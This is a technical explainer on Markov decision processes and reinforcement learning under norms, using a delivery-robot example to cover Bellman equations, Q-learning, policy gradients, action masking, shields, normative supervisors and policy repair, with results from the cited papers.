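# Markov decision processes and discounted-return reinforcement learning under norms

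## The decision problem: states, actions, rewards, policies and norms

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a sequence of decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action, receives a numerical reward, and moves to a new state. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that finds good ways of acting in such a model from experience, usually without knowing the model's probabilities in advance. The standard aim is to maximize the expected discounted return, the sum of all future rewards with later rewards counting for less. People have applied the framework to stock control, robot arms, board games, and the training of language models.

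A norm is an obligation, prohibition or permission about how an agent ought to behave, which the agent may be able to violate. For example, drivers ought to stop at a red light, and strangers ought to keep out of private gardens. A plain MDP has no separate component for such rules. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) point out in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* that agents trained by reinforcement learning put high rewards above everything else, so they often learn behaviour that violates human norms. Researchers have proposed several remedies with quite different guarantees, but all of them modify the same underlying decision problem.

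### States, actions and rewards

An MDP consists of:

- a set of states $S$;
- for each state $s$, a set $A(s)$ of the actions available there;
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, the chance of arriving in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$;
- a reward function $R(s,a,s')$, which attaches a number to each such transition;
- a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, which sets how much less a later reward counts.

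The MDP is finite if it has finitely many states and actions.

Most of what follows uses one small example. A delivery robot is at a depot, state D, with a parcel for a customer at state C. It has two actions. "Cut" takes it straight through a private garden to the customer, for a reward of 10. "Road" takes it to state R, a point on the public road, for a reward of 0. From R, its only action is "deliver", which takes it to the customer for the same reward of 10, one step later than "cut" would. State C is terminal, so the delivery ends there and no further reward arrives. In the notation above, $A(D)$ = {cut, road} and $A(R)$ = {deliver}.

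Sutton and Barto (2018), in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, describe the steps as successive stages of decision making, which need not be fixed intervals of time. Their examples of actions range from setting the voltage on a robot's motor to choosing whether to have lunch. States can range from raw sensor readings to symbolic descriptions of the objects in a room. The modeller chooses the steps, actions and states before considering how the agent will learn.

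"Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto recommend reading this as a restriction on the state rather than on the process. The state must include everything about the past that makes a difference for the future. If the robot's battery runs down as it drives and an empty battery strands it, "at the depot" is not an adequate state, because two robots there with different charges face different futures. Adding the charge, as in "at the depot with 40% charge", may make the state adequate. Adding history to the state also handles norms about the past, such as a rule against entering the garden twice in one day, but it increases the number of states.

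### Policies, returns and values

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy $\pi$ gives one action $\pi(s)$ for each state, and a randomised policy gives probabilities $\pi(a \mid s)$. Both kinds are stationary, meaning the same rule applies every time the agent returns to a state. More general policies could also depend on the time step or the whole history of the episode. A proof below shows, for the case without constraints, that the agent gains nothing from this extra freedom.

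The return from step $t$ onwards is

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1},$$

where $r_t$ is the reward for the action taken at step $t$. The second equality says that the return is the reward now plus the discounted return from the next step. Almost everything in the theory comes out of that recursion.

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the robot gets a return of 10 if it cuts through the garden and $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$ if it takes the road.

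Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, gives two reasons for discounting. First, it keeps the return finite when the interaction never ends. If no reward exceeds 10 and $\gamma = 0.9$, no return can exceed $10/(1-0.9) = 100$. Second, it makes the agent prefer shorter paths to a reward, even without a penalty for time. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and about 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. At $\gamma = 0$ the agent considers only the next reward. Murphy also interprets discounting by $\gamma$ as assuming that the interaction ends at each step with probability $1-\gamma$. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, $\gamma = 0.95$ corresponds to an expected lifetime of 20 steps, or two seconds, which is short for a robot with social obligations. If the same factor is applied to violations, a late violation counts for less than an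 early one.

Since chance enters into the transitions, the agent can only maximise the return on average. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return for an agent that starts in $s$ and follows policy $\pi$. The action-value function, or Q-function, $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return for an agent that starts in $s$, takes action $a$ once whatever $\pi$ prescribes, and follows $\pi$ from then on. By the recursion for the return,

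$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^\pi(s')\big], \qquad V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^\pi(s,a).$$

For the robot, the value of state R is 10, the action value of "cut" at the depot is 10 and that of "road" is 9. A randomised policy that cuts with probability $p$ has the value $10p + 9(1-p) = 9 + p$ at the depot. This is highest at $p = 1$, because randomising averages the two action values and an average cannot exceed the larger of the two.

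### The Bellman optimality equation

There are too many policies to find the best one by computing the value of each. A problem with 50 states and two actions in each has $2^{50}$ deterministic stationary policies, roughly a million billion, not counting randomised and history-dependent ones.

Bellman (1957), in *A Markovian Decision Process*, used a recurrence that takes a maximum over decisions at each stage, and applied it to the inspection and replacement of machine parts. The recurrence rests on the principle of optimality from his survey *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1954). Howard (2002), in *Comments on the Origin and Application of Markov Decision Processes*, recalls that work on catalogue mailings for the retailer Sears, Roebuck led him to policy iteration, the method of his 1960 book. Policy iteration alternates between computing the values of the current policy and switching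 each state to its best action under those values.

The principle of optimality holds that, whatever the first state and the first decision were, the remaining decisions of an optimal policy must themselves be optimal for the state that the first decision led to. The optimality equation turns this into algebra. Let $V^*(s)$ stand for the highest expected return that any policy at all can achieve from $s$, counting policies that randomise and policies that look back at the whole history. An agent in $s$ takes some action $a$, collects the reward and lands in $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. From there it can expect at most $V^*(s')$, by definition. So an agent that takes $a$ can expect at most

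$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')\big],$$

and an agent that randomises can expect at most an average of such numbers, which never exceeds the largest of them. The agent can also get as close to the largest as it likes, by taking the action that yields it and then following a policy that is as good as possible from wherever it lands. The upper bound and the achievable value therefore coincide:

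$$V^*(s) = \max_{a \in A(s)} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')\big].$$

This is the Bellman optimality equation. For action values it reads

$$Q^*(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\Big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a' \in A(s')} Q^*(s',a')\Big].$$

The equation has $V^*$ on both sides, but the discount factor ensures that it has exactly one solution. The right-hand side is an operation that turns one table of state values into another. If two tables differ by at most $d$ in every state, the resulting tables differ by at most $\gamma d$, because the old values enter only through $\gamma$ times an average, and taking a maximum cannot widen the gap. There cannot be two different solutions, because the operation would leave both unchanged while shrinking the gap between them. Repeating the operation from any starting table, a method called value iteration, converges to the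 solution. With $\gamma = 0.9$, each sweep over the states removes at least a tenth of the remaining error, and 44 sweeps bring the error below a hundredth of its original size.

The robot example needs far fewer sweeps. If all values start at zero, the depot and state R both have the value 10 after one sweep, but the action value of "road" is still 0 because the reward at the customer's door has only been carried back as far as state R. The second sweep gives "road" its correct value of 9, and nothing changes after that.

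The agent gets a policy from the table by taking an action with the highest $Q^*$ in each state. Because this policy always takes the maximising action, $V^*$ satisfies the policy's ordinary value equation as well as the optimality equation. The ordinary equation also has a single solution, by the same shrinking argument, so the policy's value equals $V^*$ in every state and the policy is optimal wherever the agent starts. The policy is deterministic, since it names one action per state, and stationary, since the table does not change over time. Finiteness matters only in guaranteeing that a maximising action exists. When two actions tie, the agent may choose between them at random, but it gains nothing by doing so.

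The result depends on there being no constraints. Without them, the best action in state R does not depend on how the robot got there, or on what it would have done had things gone differently at the depot. A limit on the robot's conduct as a whole, such as one violation in ten trips, links those decisions, because leeway used in one state is no longer available in another. The argument can then no longer treat each state separately.

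### Learning when the probabilities are unknown

Value iteration needs the transition probabilities, and in practice the designer seldom has them. Q-learning does without. The agent keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$ and corrects one entry after each step. If it took action $a$ in state $s$, received reward $r$ and arrived in $s'$, the correction is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\Big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\Big],$$

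where $\alpha$, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1. The first two terms in the brackets are the right-hand side of the Bellman optimality equation with one observed transition in place of the average over all of them.

Suppose that, partway through training, the robot's table has estimates of 4 for "road" at the depot and 8 for "deliver" in state R, and that $\alpha = 0.5$. The robot takes the road and receives a reward of 0. The target is $0 + 0.9 \times 8 = 7.2$ and the error is $7.2 - 4 = 3.2$. Adding half the error to the old estimate gives a new estimate of 5.6. As the estimate for "deliver" rises towards 10, the target rises towards 9, and the estimate for "road" follows it. If the road sometimes led elsewhere, individual targets would vary, and a learning rate that falls slowly over time would average them out. None of these calculations requires the value of any probability.

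The agent has to keep trying every action, including ones that look bad. It commonly does this by choosing the action with the highest estimated value most of the time and a random action otherwise. This is awkward for an agent under norms, because trying an action can mean violating a norm. A robot that doesn't yet know the value of "cut", for example, learns it by driving through the garden.

A table is also impossible when the states are, say, camera images. Deep Q-networks replace it with a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs one estimate per action. The network is trained on a stored sample of past transitions. According to Neufeld and colleagues, this breaks the correlation between consecutive experiences and stabilises training.

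Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly instead of relying mainly on a table of values. The policy has parameters $\theta$, such as the weights of a neural network, and its expected return is a function $J(\theta)$. The agent runs the policy, estimates the direction in which a small change of $\theta$ would raise $J$, and moves $\theta$ a step in that direction. The standard estimate multiplies each run's return by the change of $\theta$ that would make the run's actions more likely, so runs with high returns shift the policy towards their actions more strongly than runs with low returns do.

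In the robot example, let a single parameter $\theta$ set the probability $p$ of cutting through by the logistic function, $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and start at $p = 0.5$. The expected return is $9 + p$, and its slope with respect to $\theta$ is $p(1-p) = 0.25$. A run that cuts through contributes $10 \times 0.5 = 5$ to the estimate of this slope, and a run that takes the road contributes $9 \times (-0.5) = -4.5$. The two runs are equally likely, so the estimate averages 0.25, which matches the slope. Single runs, however, give estimates of 5 or −4.5, which are very noisy for a slope this small. Subtracting the average return of 9.5 from each run's return removes the noise in this example, because the contributions become $0.5 \times 0.5$ and $(-0.5) \times (-0.5)$, both exactly 0.25. Practical methods therefore use an estimate of the advantage, which is how much better an action is than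 the policy's average in that state. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Neufeld and colleagues use alongside deep Q-networks, also limits how far a single update can move the policy.

Both methods lead the robot into the garden. Q-learning arrives at values of 10 for the garden and 9 for the alternative, so it selects the garden, and the policy gradient pushes $p$ towards 1. Both solve the problem correctly as posed, but the problem leaves out the garden's owner.

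### What the agent can do and what it may do

Neufeld and colleagues use a notation from deontic logic, the logic of duties, that covers the kinds of norm needed here. An obligation $O(\alpha)$ makes $\alpha$ obligatory. A prohibition $F(\alpha)$ is an obligation to refrain, $O(\neg\alpha)$. A permission $P(\alpha)$, in the strong sense they adopt, is an exception to an obligation that would otherwise apply, not merely the absence of a prohibition. Norms are often conditional. The norm $O(\alpha \mid \beta)$ makes $\alpha$ obligatory whenever $\beta$ holds, and the agent violates it when $\beta$ holds and $\alpha$ does not. For example, "Keep out of private gardens" is a prohibition, and "Robots carrying urgent medicine may cross" is a permission that lifts it for those trips only. Other norms have deadlines or remain in force over a period of time, so one cannot judge compliance with them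 from a single step.

These are all regulative norms, which govern behaviour. Constitutive norms determine what counts as what, for example which strips of grass count as a private garden. An MDP takes these classifications as given. They are usually supplied through a labelled MDP, in which states or transitions are marked with the facts that norms refer to, such as "in a private garden". Neufeld and colleagues concede that correct labels are a strong assumption for many real problems, and suggest that a separate component, such as an image recogniser, could provide them. If the recogniser labels a private garden as a park, a method that enforces the norm perfectly will still let the robot through.

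Given the labels, the norms determine the permitted action set in each state, which consists of the actions in $A(s)$ that the norms do not forbid there. At the depot, the robot can cut or take the road, but the norms permit only the road.

The two sets are easy to confuse, partly because $A(s)$ can reflect the modeller's choices as well as physical limits. In an example by Sutton and Barto, a robot collects empty cans in an office. With a low battery it can search, wait or recharge. With a full battery it can only search or wait, and the reason given is that recharging would always be foolish. The robot could still drive to its charger, but the modellers left the action out for convenience. A modeller could leave "cut" out of $A(D)$ in the same way. That would settle this case, but the model would no longer distinguish a robot that cannot enter the garden from one that ought not to. *Norm-Governed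 Multi-Agent Decision-Making in Simulator-Coupled Environments* (2025), a model of reinsurance decisions, partly follows this approach. It combines norms and outside constraints into one set of feasible state-action pairs, and every acceptable policy has to stay inside that set. This may do no harm when computing a compliant policy, but it becomes a problem once the agent has broken a norm or cannot avoid breaking one, because the model then provides no way to determine which violation would be less serious.

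*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark designed so that an agent cannot work out what is permitted simply by finding out what is possible. The agent enters a simulated community, such as a café or a post office, as a newcomer with errands to run and a norm to discover. The 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary, such as a marked zone that nobody may enter, a direction in which everyone must circulate, or a queue that has to bend in a certain way. An agent that violates the norm still gets where it was going, but then receives a public sanction. Formally, each norm assigns every transition a 1 if it is permissible and a 0 if it is not, and the sanction signal is one minus that number. Every test episode is built so that the shortest path violates the norm.

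They also use two scores. Task success measures whether the newcomer reached its goals, and joint success requires that it reached all of them without any violations. The best language model they tested achieved joint success in 55.3% of test episodes. This is weak evidence about agents that already know their norms, because the newcomer had to infer an unstated rule as well as follow it. The formal methods for MDPs mostly address agents that know their norms because the designer writes them down.

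The purpose of rewards is another reason to account for them separately from norms. Sutton and Barto advise that the reward signal should communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved", and they warn that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may capture pieces and lose the game. Norms largely concern how a goal is achieved. Yet the same chapter suggests giving the can-collecting robot a negative reward when somebody yells at it, which builds a social sanction into the reward. This example is in tension with the advice, and the literature on norms is similarly divided.

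Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, argue for keeping norms separate from the reward. Their example is a home-care robot that has to remind a person to take medication, help with the shower and make breakfast. A reward for finishing quickly is simple to write, but the quickest order may clash with the expectations that breakfast usually follows the shower, that medication follows breakfast except on fasting days, and that the person may linger over her coffee. They argue that writing a single reward that strikes this balance is full of pitfalls, so they use the reward to describe the mission and state the norms in a separate logic. The argument seems persuasive as a point about engineering, because people can read and correct a written rule more easily than a set of weights, but it does not show that no suitable reward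 exists.

### The garden and the blocked road

The delivery robot also has a violation cost, a number assigned when a transition violates a norm and counted separately from the reward. Driving through the garden has a violation cost of 1, and everything else has a violation cost of 0. Taking the road avoids the violation but lowers the return from 10 to 9, so the policy with the highest return violates the norm every time.

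This version is easy because the agent always has an option that violates no norm. In the blocked-road variant, it may have no such option, because "road" leads to state R with probability 0.9 and to state B, a stretch of road closed by roadworks, with probability 0.1. The only action out of B, "cross", goes through the garden to the customer. It earns the usual reward of 10 and has a violation cost of 1.

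| State | Action | Next state | Probability, basic version | Probability, blocked-road variant | Reward | Violation cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | cut | C | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| D | road | R | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| D | road | B | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| R | deliver | C | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| B | cross | C | (no state B) | 1 | 10 | 1 |

The returns do not change, because the robot reaches the customer on the second step whether or not the road is blocked. "Road" is still worth 9 and "cut" 10. The probability of a violation does change. A robot that cuts with probability $p$ now enters the garden with probability $p + 0.1(1-p) = 0.1 + 0.9p$, which is never less than 0.1. In state B the robot has only one available action, and that action is forbidden, so the permitted action set is empty. The robot risks reaching B by choosing "road", which itself breaks no rule.

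### Maximising over the policies that the norms allow

Write $s_0$ for the state in which the agent starts and $\Pi_N$ for the set of policies that the norms allow. The problem is then to

$$\text{maximise } V^\pi(s_0) \text{ over all policies } \pi \text{ in } \Pi_N.$$

Makarova and Abbas aim to find a policy that maximises the agent's utility among all policies that satisfy the normative constraints. A policy in $\Pi_N$ is feasible. In the basic version of the example, if a feasible policy is one that never enters the garden, the solution is "road", with a value of 9.

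The formula does not specify when the norms allow a policy, and in the blocked-road example the outcome depends on this. If allowed policies must never violate the norm, $\Pi_N$ is empty and the problem has no solution. If they may violate it on at most one trip in ten, "road" is the only feasible policy. If violations only incur a penalty, every policy is feasible, and the robot's choice depends on the size of the penalty.

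## Removing forbidden actions from the choice

The most direct way to add norms to an MDP is to take the forbidden actions away. Write $A_N(s)$ for the permitted action set in state $s$. If every non-terminal state keeps at least one permitted action, replacing $A(s)$ by $A_N(s)$ gives another MDP. It has the same states, probabilities, rewards and discount factor, and fewer actions. The argument for the Bellman optimality equation never depended on which actions a state offers, so the equation still holds with a maximum over the smaller set:

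$$V_N^*(s) = \max_{a \in A_N(s)} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V_N^*(s')\big].$$

Value iteration still converges to the only solution, and some deterministic stationary policy is optimal among all policies that use only permitted actions.

In the basic version of the robot example, $A_N(D)$ = {road}, so the depot has a value of 9, compared with 10 without the norm. The difference of 1 is the return the robot loses by complying. This loss can never be negative, because every policy in the reduced MDP is also available in the original one. It depends on the state (at R it is zero) and on the discount factor (with $\gamma = 0.99$ it falls to 0.1).

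### Masking the forbidden actions

The designer usually leaves the learning algorithm unchanged and masks the forbidden actions. With Q-learning, the agent picks the action with the highest $Q(s,a)$ among those in $A_N(s)$, and its random exploratory actions come from the same set. The robot can therefore learn without driving through the garden.

The mask must also apply to the maximum inside the Q-learning update. Suppose the robot starts one step earlier, in a warehouse, where it can either drive to the depot for a reward of 0 or hand the parcel to a courier for a final reward of 8.5. If the update still takes its maximum over all actions, it values the depot at 10 and driving there at $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, so the robot drives. But at the depot the mask allows only the road, which is worth 9, so the robot's return from the warehouse is $0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$, less than the 8.5 it would have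 got from the courier. Similarly, a policy that is trained without a mask and masked afterwards will comply, but it may not be the best compliant policy.

For a randomised policy, masking means setting the forbidden probabilities to zero and rescaling the others so that they add up to 1:

$$\pi_N(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{b \in A_N(s)} \pi(b \mid s)} \quad \text{for } a \in A_N(s).$$

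If the robot could also wait at the depot, and its policy gave 0.7 to "cut", 0.2 to "road" and 0.1 to "wait", the masked policy would take the road with probability 2/3 and wait with probability 1/3. The formula is undefined if the original policy put all its probability on forbidden actions. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, use the uniform distribution over the allowed actions in that case. A robot that had learned always to cut would then take the road or wait with probability 1/2 each.

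*Norm-Governed Multi-Agent Decision-Making in Simulator-Coupled Environments* has a lemma about corrections of this kind. For a single agent it runs as follows. Let $\mathcal F$ be the paper's set of feasible state-action pairs. Take any policy $\pi$, and assume that every forbidden pair $(s,a)$ has a closest allowed action in $s$, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. Then there is a policy $\pi'$ that gives each allowed action the same probability as $\pi$ does, and for which

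$$\Pr\big[(s_t,a_t) \in \mathcal F \text{ for all } t\big] = 1.$$

The proof builds $\pi'$ by moving the probability of each forbidden action onto its closest allowed one.

Taken literally, the clause about equal probabilities is too strong. If $\pi$ cuts half the time and takes the road half the time, $\pi'$ has to take the road every time, so the road's probability rises from 1/2 to 1. The construction supports the weaker claim that $\pi'$ equals $\pi$ wherever $\pi$ already complied, and that elsewhere no allowed action loses probability.

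The lemma also does not guarantee a high return. "Closest" means most similar by some measure, and the allowed action most similar to driving through a garden might be stopping at its gate, which never delivers the parcel. So $\pi'$ can have a return of 0 when another compliant policy has a return of 9. Finding the best compliant policy still requires solving the Bellman equation over the permitted sets. The lemma also assumes that every state has a closest allowed action, which excludes the hardest case, since there is none in state B of the blocked-road variant.

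### Planning ahead

State B also shows why a filter that checks one step at a time can fail. At the depot, the filter removes "cut" and allows "road". The robot then arrives at B one time in ten, where it can no longer comply.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, give the example of a car heading for a cliff. To keep the car from going over, the controller has to brake long before the edge, while nothing abnormal has happened yet. It must avoid every state from which the fall has become unavoidable. For a finite MDP, a simple backward computation finds those states:

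1. Start with all states and all permitted actions.
2. Delete every non-terminal state that has no action left.
3. Delete every action that has a positive probability of leading to a deleted state.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a round deletes nothing.

The procedure stops because there are finitely many states and actions to delete. From any surviving state, the agent can keep taking surviving actions forever without a violation, because these actions lead only to other surviving states. From a deleted state, the agent cannot be sure of complying, because every permitted action has some chance of leading to a state deleted in an earlier round, and a chain of such steps can end in a state with no permitted action. The surviving states are therefore exactly those from which the agent can be certain of complying.

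In the blocked-road variant, no action is permitted at B, so the first round deletes B and then "road", which can lead there. The norm had already removed "cut", so D has no action left and the second round deletes it, leaving only R and C. The robot starts at D, so no policy is certain to comply.

Suppose the depot also had a towpath that always reached the customer without touching the garden, two steps later than the road. D would then remain, with the towpath as its only action. The return would be $0.9^3 \times 10 = 7.29$ and the price of compliance 2.71. Most of that loss comes from removing the 10% risk on the road. The computation would also delete "road" if the risk were one in a million, because it checks only whether the probability is positive.

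### Shields

A shield applies the result of such a computation while the agent is running. Alshiekh and colleagues place it either before the learner, where it supplies a list of safe actions at each step, or after the learner, where it replaces the chosen action only if that action is unsafe. They compute the shield in advance by solving a game in which the system picks actions, the environment picks outcomes, and the system wins if no violation ever occurs. The states from which the system can always win correspond to those that survive the deletion procedure. The shield works both during and after training, and it requires little knowledge of the learning algorithm.

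A shield needs a model of the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues require only a coarse one, which can be finite even when the real MDP is infinite and may omit anything irrelevant to the rule. A shield for the garden norm would need a map of gardens and possible road closures, but not the parcel's weight. The model must be conservative, meaning that it includes everything the real environment might do. If the map left out roadworks, the shield would treat "road" as safe and its guarantee would be false.

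Preparing such a model is laborious. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that shielding is rarely used in reinforcement-learning research, although its theory is well developed, and that deriving a suitable abstraction takes considerable expertise in symbolic modelling. The paper offers tempestry, a toolchain that builds shielding into a standard programming interface for training environments.

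In the blocked-road variant, a shield that allows only actions certain to avoid a violation leaves the robot at D with no actions. Probabilistic shields allow some risk. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) used probabilistic model checking, which computes the probability of an event from a model of the system, to track safety during learning. The δ-shield from this line of work compares the lowest violation probability that any policy can achieve from the current state with the lowest achievable after the proposed action. With δ = 0.5, it blocks any action that more than doubles the lowest achievable risk.

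A δ-shield checks each choice separately, so the risks it allows can add up. Heck and colleagues give an example with two optional risks of 10% each, followed by a 10% risk that the agent cannot avoid. The lowest achievable total risk is 10%. Taking only one of the optional risks raises it to $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$, which is less than double, so a δ-shield with δ = 0.5 allows either one. It also allows the agent to take both, which results in a 27.1% chance of disaster.

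Heck and colleagues also prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, no shield of this general kind can block every unsafe policy without interfering with some safe ones. Suppose half of the robot's parcels go east and half go west, with a tempting garden on each route, and the norm allows a violation on at most half of all trips. A robot that cuts through only one of the gardens complies, but a robot that cuts through both does not. If the shield blocks a robot that is about to cut in the east, it interferes with a compliant policy. If it lets the robot through, it must block cutting in the west, which interferes with another compliant policy. The conflict arises because the limit applies to all the trips the robot might make, while the shield observes only the trip in progress. Their proof uses an MDP with five states. At a limit of 0, the classical shield blocks every unsafe policy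 without interfering with any safe one.

Their own solution settles such conflicts in advance. The shield starts by allowing only the safest actions. It then takes choices one by one from a log of the agent's behaviour, computes the highest violation probability among all the policies it would allow with that choice added, and keeps the choice only if the limit still holds. In the garden example, whichever side comes first in the log gets the leeway. The shield can also add choices while the agent is operating, but only between episodes. Updating it mid-trip would bring back the original problem, with the robot getting approval for the east on eastern trips and for the west on western ones.

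Heck and colleagues tested these shields on small grid worlds and a power-management problem. In one drone-delivery model, an agent trained only for reward crashed or failed in some other forbidden way with probability 0.240. With a limit of 0.2, the classical shield cut this to zero but allowed only 20.7% of the agent's choices. An additive variant of the δ-shield allowed every choice, so the probability stayed at 0.240. The shield built from logs lowered the probability to exactly the limit, 0.200, and allowed 65.6% of choices. At a limit of 0.05, it allowed 25.9%, only slightly more than the classical shield's 20.7%. The agents and models were simple, and the construction needs the full MDP, including its probabilities.

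### Shields from samples

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, drop the assumption of known probabilities. Their shield keeps a violation budget, the probability of a violation that the agent may still run. Suppose the limit in the blocked-road variant is 0.2. The robot starts with a budget of 0.2. Entering the garden takes a budget of 1, and so does arriving at B, where a violation is certain, while R needs none. The shield allows a choice if the expected budget needed after the step is no more than the budget before it. Cutting with probability $q$ therefore requires

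$$q + 0.1(1-q) \le 0.2,$$

which gives $q \le 1/9$. The robot may cut on up to one trip in nine, and its value rises from 9 to about 9.11.

At each step the agent also chooses how to divide the budget among the states it might reach next, so the impossibility proof does not apply to this method. In the east-west example, the agent has to assign its leeway to one side or the other before it knows where the parcel is going, so the shield no longer depends on what the agent would have done on the other route. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues can therefore prove, for a known set of possible probabilities and under mild conditions, that every policy the shield allows is safe and that the shield allows every safe policy, up to an approximation error.

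The method estimates the transition probabilities from samples. It computes a confidence interval for each one, and the shield uses the worst values in those intervals. If the designer tries "road" 100 times and finds it blocked 10 times, the 95% interval for the chance of a closure is about 0.049 to 0.176. The shield then allows the robot to cut on at most 3% of trips instead of 11%. With one closure in 10 tries, the interval extends to 0.445, so no shield can guarantee the limit of 0.2.

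A shield built only on the observed frequency can make a different mistake, because there is a 35% chance that 10 tries include no closure. It would then treat the road as free of risk and let the robot cut on 20% of trips, which gives a true violation probability of $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.28$.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested shields on two variants each of a media-streaming problem, a grid world with bombs and the video game Pacman, using between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair. Shields based on observed frequencies often missed the required safety level at small and moderate sample sizes, although their rewards were often high. The robust shields met it whenever the method could build one, but they reduced rewards considerably when there were few samples. In a slippery version of Pacman, the method sometimes could not build a shield. Each safety figure is based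 on only 15 evaluation episodes and three random seeds, so the support for the guarantee comes mostly from the proof.

This works only if the designer has a simulator in which to try every action in every state, including the forbidden ones. If the possible transitions are unknown, the designer must also assume a minimum probability for any that exist, because no number of samples can rule out a transition that hasn't been observed.

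Sometimes the labels are uncertain. For example, an image recogniser may assign only an 80% probability to a lawn being private. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) reweights the policy by the probability that each action is safe, whereas other shields accept or reject actions. Suppose the robot was equally likely to cut across the lawn or take the road. If cutting across is permissible with probability 0.2 and taking the road is certainly permissible, the weights become 0.1 and 0.5, and the chance of cutting across falls to one in six. The paper claims convergence guarantees for deep reinforcement learning that rejection-based shields lack. However, an action that is probably forbidden keeps some of its probability.

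### Checking norms with a reasoner

So far the permitted action sets have been given, but with many norms and exceptions they have to be worked out. *Norm compliance for reinforcement learning agents* (Neufeld, 2023) does this with a module called the Normative Supervisor. In each state, it translates the agent's situation and the norms into a defeasible deontic logic, in which one rule can override another. A theorem prover then determines which actions comply, and the supervisor removes the rest. If the robot is carrying urgent medicine, the permission to cross overrides the prohibition, so "cut" stays in the set. Neufeld calls this online compliance checking. Adding a norm requires editing the rules but not retraining the agent.

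When no action complies, the supervisor chooses a "lesser evil". At B this makes no difference, because the robot has only one action. If B also had an exit across a school playground, the supervisor would have to compare two violations, and a plain set of permitted actions gives it no way to do so.

The supervisor checks each state separately, so it would send the robot down the road towards B like any other one-step filter. Neufeld calls the techniques in the dissertation "effective, albeit flawed" and recommends combining the filter with training under penalties for violations (see "Penalties for violations and priorities among norms").

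### Repairing a trained policy

Adam and Eiter (2025), in *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*, extend the check further into the future. They want to keep a trained agent operating when a new norm appears, until it can be retrained. A policy fix is a changed policy that minimises the total penalty for violations in the worst case the environment can produce. Ties go to the policy closest to the trained agent's ranking of actions. A utility-based fix instead maximises expected reward minus the worst-case penalty.

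Finding an exact fix can take a great deal of computation, so the method plans only $k$ steps ahead, carries out the first action and plans again. It uses answer set programming, in which a solver searches for solutions to a set of logical rules with the lowest total penalty. One part of the program proposes a sequence of actions, and another checks it against every possible behaviour of the environment. To save time, the program can leave out surroundings beyond a radius $r$ of the agent.

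In the blocked-road variant, the worst-case criterion makes a violation more likely when the robot looks further ahead. With $k = 1$ the fix chooses "road", which has a 10% chance of a violation. With $k = 2$ the worst case of "road" is a violation at B, and "cut" is also a violation, so the penalties tie. The robot then follows its original preference and cuts, which makes a violation certain. A heavier penalty for earlier violations, which Adam and Eiter use in their experiments, would break the tie in favour of the road. The case still shows that a worst-case method can rank two actions equally despite a large difference in their probability of a violation.

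Their first two experiments used grid games and utility-based fixes. In Gardener, an agent crosses a board to a target and kills any plant or frog it runs into. The frogs move unpredictably. The new norm forbids killing. In Pacman, the "vegan" norm forbids eating ghosts, which are worth 200 points each. The Gardener figures below are for boards of 100 by 100 cells with 250 plants and 250 frogs, and the Pacman figures are averages over 1,000 games on the largest maze.

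| Configuration | Gardener: plants and frogs killed | Gardener: average time per step | Pacman: ghosts eaten | Pacman: games won | Pacman: average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained policy alone | 6.80 | 47 ms | 2.28 | 81% | 2,581 |
| Fix, $r=3$, $k=1$ | 3.26 | 284 ms | 0.07 | 76% | 2,014 |
| Fix, $r=3$, $k=4$ | 1.74 | 469 ms | 0.05 | 83% | 2,124 |
| Fix, $r=3$, $k=6$ | 1.50 | 1,438 ms | 0.05 | 83% | 2,120 |
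| Fix, $r=5$, $k=6$ | 1.68 | 6,528 ms | 0.03 | 88% | 2,212 |

Adam and Eiter note that the supervisor, as published in 2022, amounts to their method with $k = 1$. A one-step horizon was nearly enough in Pacman, where eating a ghost is a single avoidable act, and a longer horizon mainly helped the agent win. In Gardener, extending the horizon from one step to four roughly halved the killings. Extending it further gave little benefit for the added computation. The largest setting took more than six seconds per step and did no better than a setting more than four times as fast.

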